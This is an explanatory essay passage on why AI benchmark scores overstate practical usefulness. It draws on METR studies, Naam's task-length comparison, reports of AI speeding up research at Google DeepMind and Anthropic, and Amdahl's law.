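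Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI by then wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company put this down to more computing power and investment.

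On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term often refers to AI that improves itself with little human help, but The News International uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Google had already described some of this looser kind in October, but the two accounts differ on how much it contributed. Its contribution may have changed within weeks as newer models arrived, or the company may have described much the same facts differently to two audiences.

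The October report and the interview each suited Google's interest at the time, so neither deserves extra trust as a statement against interest. The October finding appears in an assessment of risks, where a large acceleration would have been alarming and might have obliged the company to add safeguards. The interview was about new products, and rapid self-improvement is good news for customers and investors.

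METR's outside assessment of research at a rival company, Anthropic, found a much larger effect. It concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The confidence interval is about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. METR sells no models, but it depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic redacted part of the report.

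The two companies may really differ, or the difference may come from how progress was measured. Google used its own internal index, and METR used the Epoch Capabilities Index. Either way, nobody can now claim as a general rule that AI does not speed up AI research, and nobody outside these companies could have measured the effect on their own.

### Why test scores and practical effects come apart

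Tests of AI usually specify the required result more exactly than jobs do. METR found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to the tasks in its first trial, but left out documentation, tests, or formatting that the project required. Such a solution would pass a benchmark that checks only whether the code works, but the project's maintainers would send it back, much as Epoch AI's staff did with the work that models produced for them.

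The writer Ramez Naam tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google had published on the tasks their own staff give to AI. For each company, he compared the longest task that AI completed 80% of the time with the length that METR's time horizons would suggest for the same models. The length suggested by METR's horizons was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times the actual length at Google.

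Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap between tests and work. He estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so any error in that conversion affects the ratios. Companies also choose which tasks to give to AI, and may judge success differently from METR. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 33 by themselves. His data still support his conclusion that forecasts built on test scores greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can do.

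Somebody also has to check what the AI produces. Suppose that a task takes a person *T* hours, that instructing the AI and checking its answer takes *c* hours, and that the answer is usable with probability *p*. If an unusable answer is worthless, the person expects to spend *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours when using AI. That is less than *T* only if

*c* < *pT*.

If the AI succeeds half the time on a task that would take a person an hour, using it saves time as long as instructing and checking take less than 30 minutes. For an expert who could do the same task in 20 minutes, the limit is ten minutes. This may be one reason the developers in METR's study lost more time on the tasks they knew best. If better models raise the success rate from 50% to 90%, the time available for instructing and checking nearly doubles.

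Whole companies can face the same obstacle. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced, but not the amount of software the firms released. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) names human review as the new bottleneck.

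Engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a share *q* of a project speeds up by a factor *s* and nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *q*) + *q*/*s*).

If writing code is 30% of the work on a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.37 times as fast. Even instant code would raise this to no more than 1.43. Reviewing the extra code may also take longer, which would reduce or cancel the gain. This makes Google's two October findings easy to reconcile, since a company can automate most of its coding and still wait for experiments to finish, computing power to become available and people to decide what to try next. The formula also shows how poorly Hinton's forecast fit the work of a hospital. If radiologists spend 36% of their time on images, software that read every image perfectly would let them do about 1.6 times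 as much work, and growing demand for scans could absorb that.

Other delays have little to do with the quality of the model. Hospitals need regulators' approval and insurance. A firm may have to reorganise its work before it benefits from a new tool, and its staff have to learn what the tool is good for. These changes take years even when everybody agrees that the technology works. But inexperience with the tool doesn't explain the slowdown METR measured very well. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

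Lack of physical skill is another obstacle in laboratories, workshops and hospitals. A novice may perform a procedure badly even after a language model explains it correctly, and the model usually can't see what went wrong. Written tests don't measure physical skill. The laboratory trial did not measure how many failures came from clumsy execution and how many from bad advice, so it can't show how much improving the models alone would help.

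### A delay or a limit

On this evidence, sceptics have a strong case that test scores were a bad guide to usefulness in 2025. The scores that impressed paid experts, working developers and people with inside knowledge were real, but AI delivered less than all three groups expected. The study of 700 firms suggests that better models had not removed the problem by autumn 2026.

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that the effects will never arrive. Ten developers took part in both of METR's trials. AI slowed work in the first and probably sped it up in the second, about a year later. The second result is uncertain, and the first came from all 16 developers, but the two confidence intervals overlap only between 2% and 9% more time. Customers spent far more on AI than even enthusiasts had predicted. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has already had a large effect on one kind of research.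 Anyone who concluded from the 2025 trial that AI does not help programmers was generalising from one group using old tools, as people did with GPT-3's failures.

"It is only a delay" can also become an excuse, because no failed forecast can refute it unless someone says how long the delay will last. A testable version would say that the effects follow test scores after a fairly steady interval. If so, the real tasks AI can do inside companies should now be growing as fast as test scores did a year or two ago. Naam reports that at OpenAI they grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap between test scores and real tasks widened. Four months at one company is too little to settle the question, but more evidence of this kind could. If the gap keeps widening while everyone has the same tools, that would suggest that tests leave out something that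 better models do not automatically supply.

For someone making a decision, a forecast that comes true much later than predicted can be as bad as a wrong one. Hinton may yet prove right about the direction, but a medical student who took his advice in 2016 would have turned down radiology, which was short of staff nine years later.
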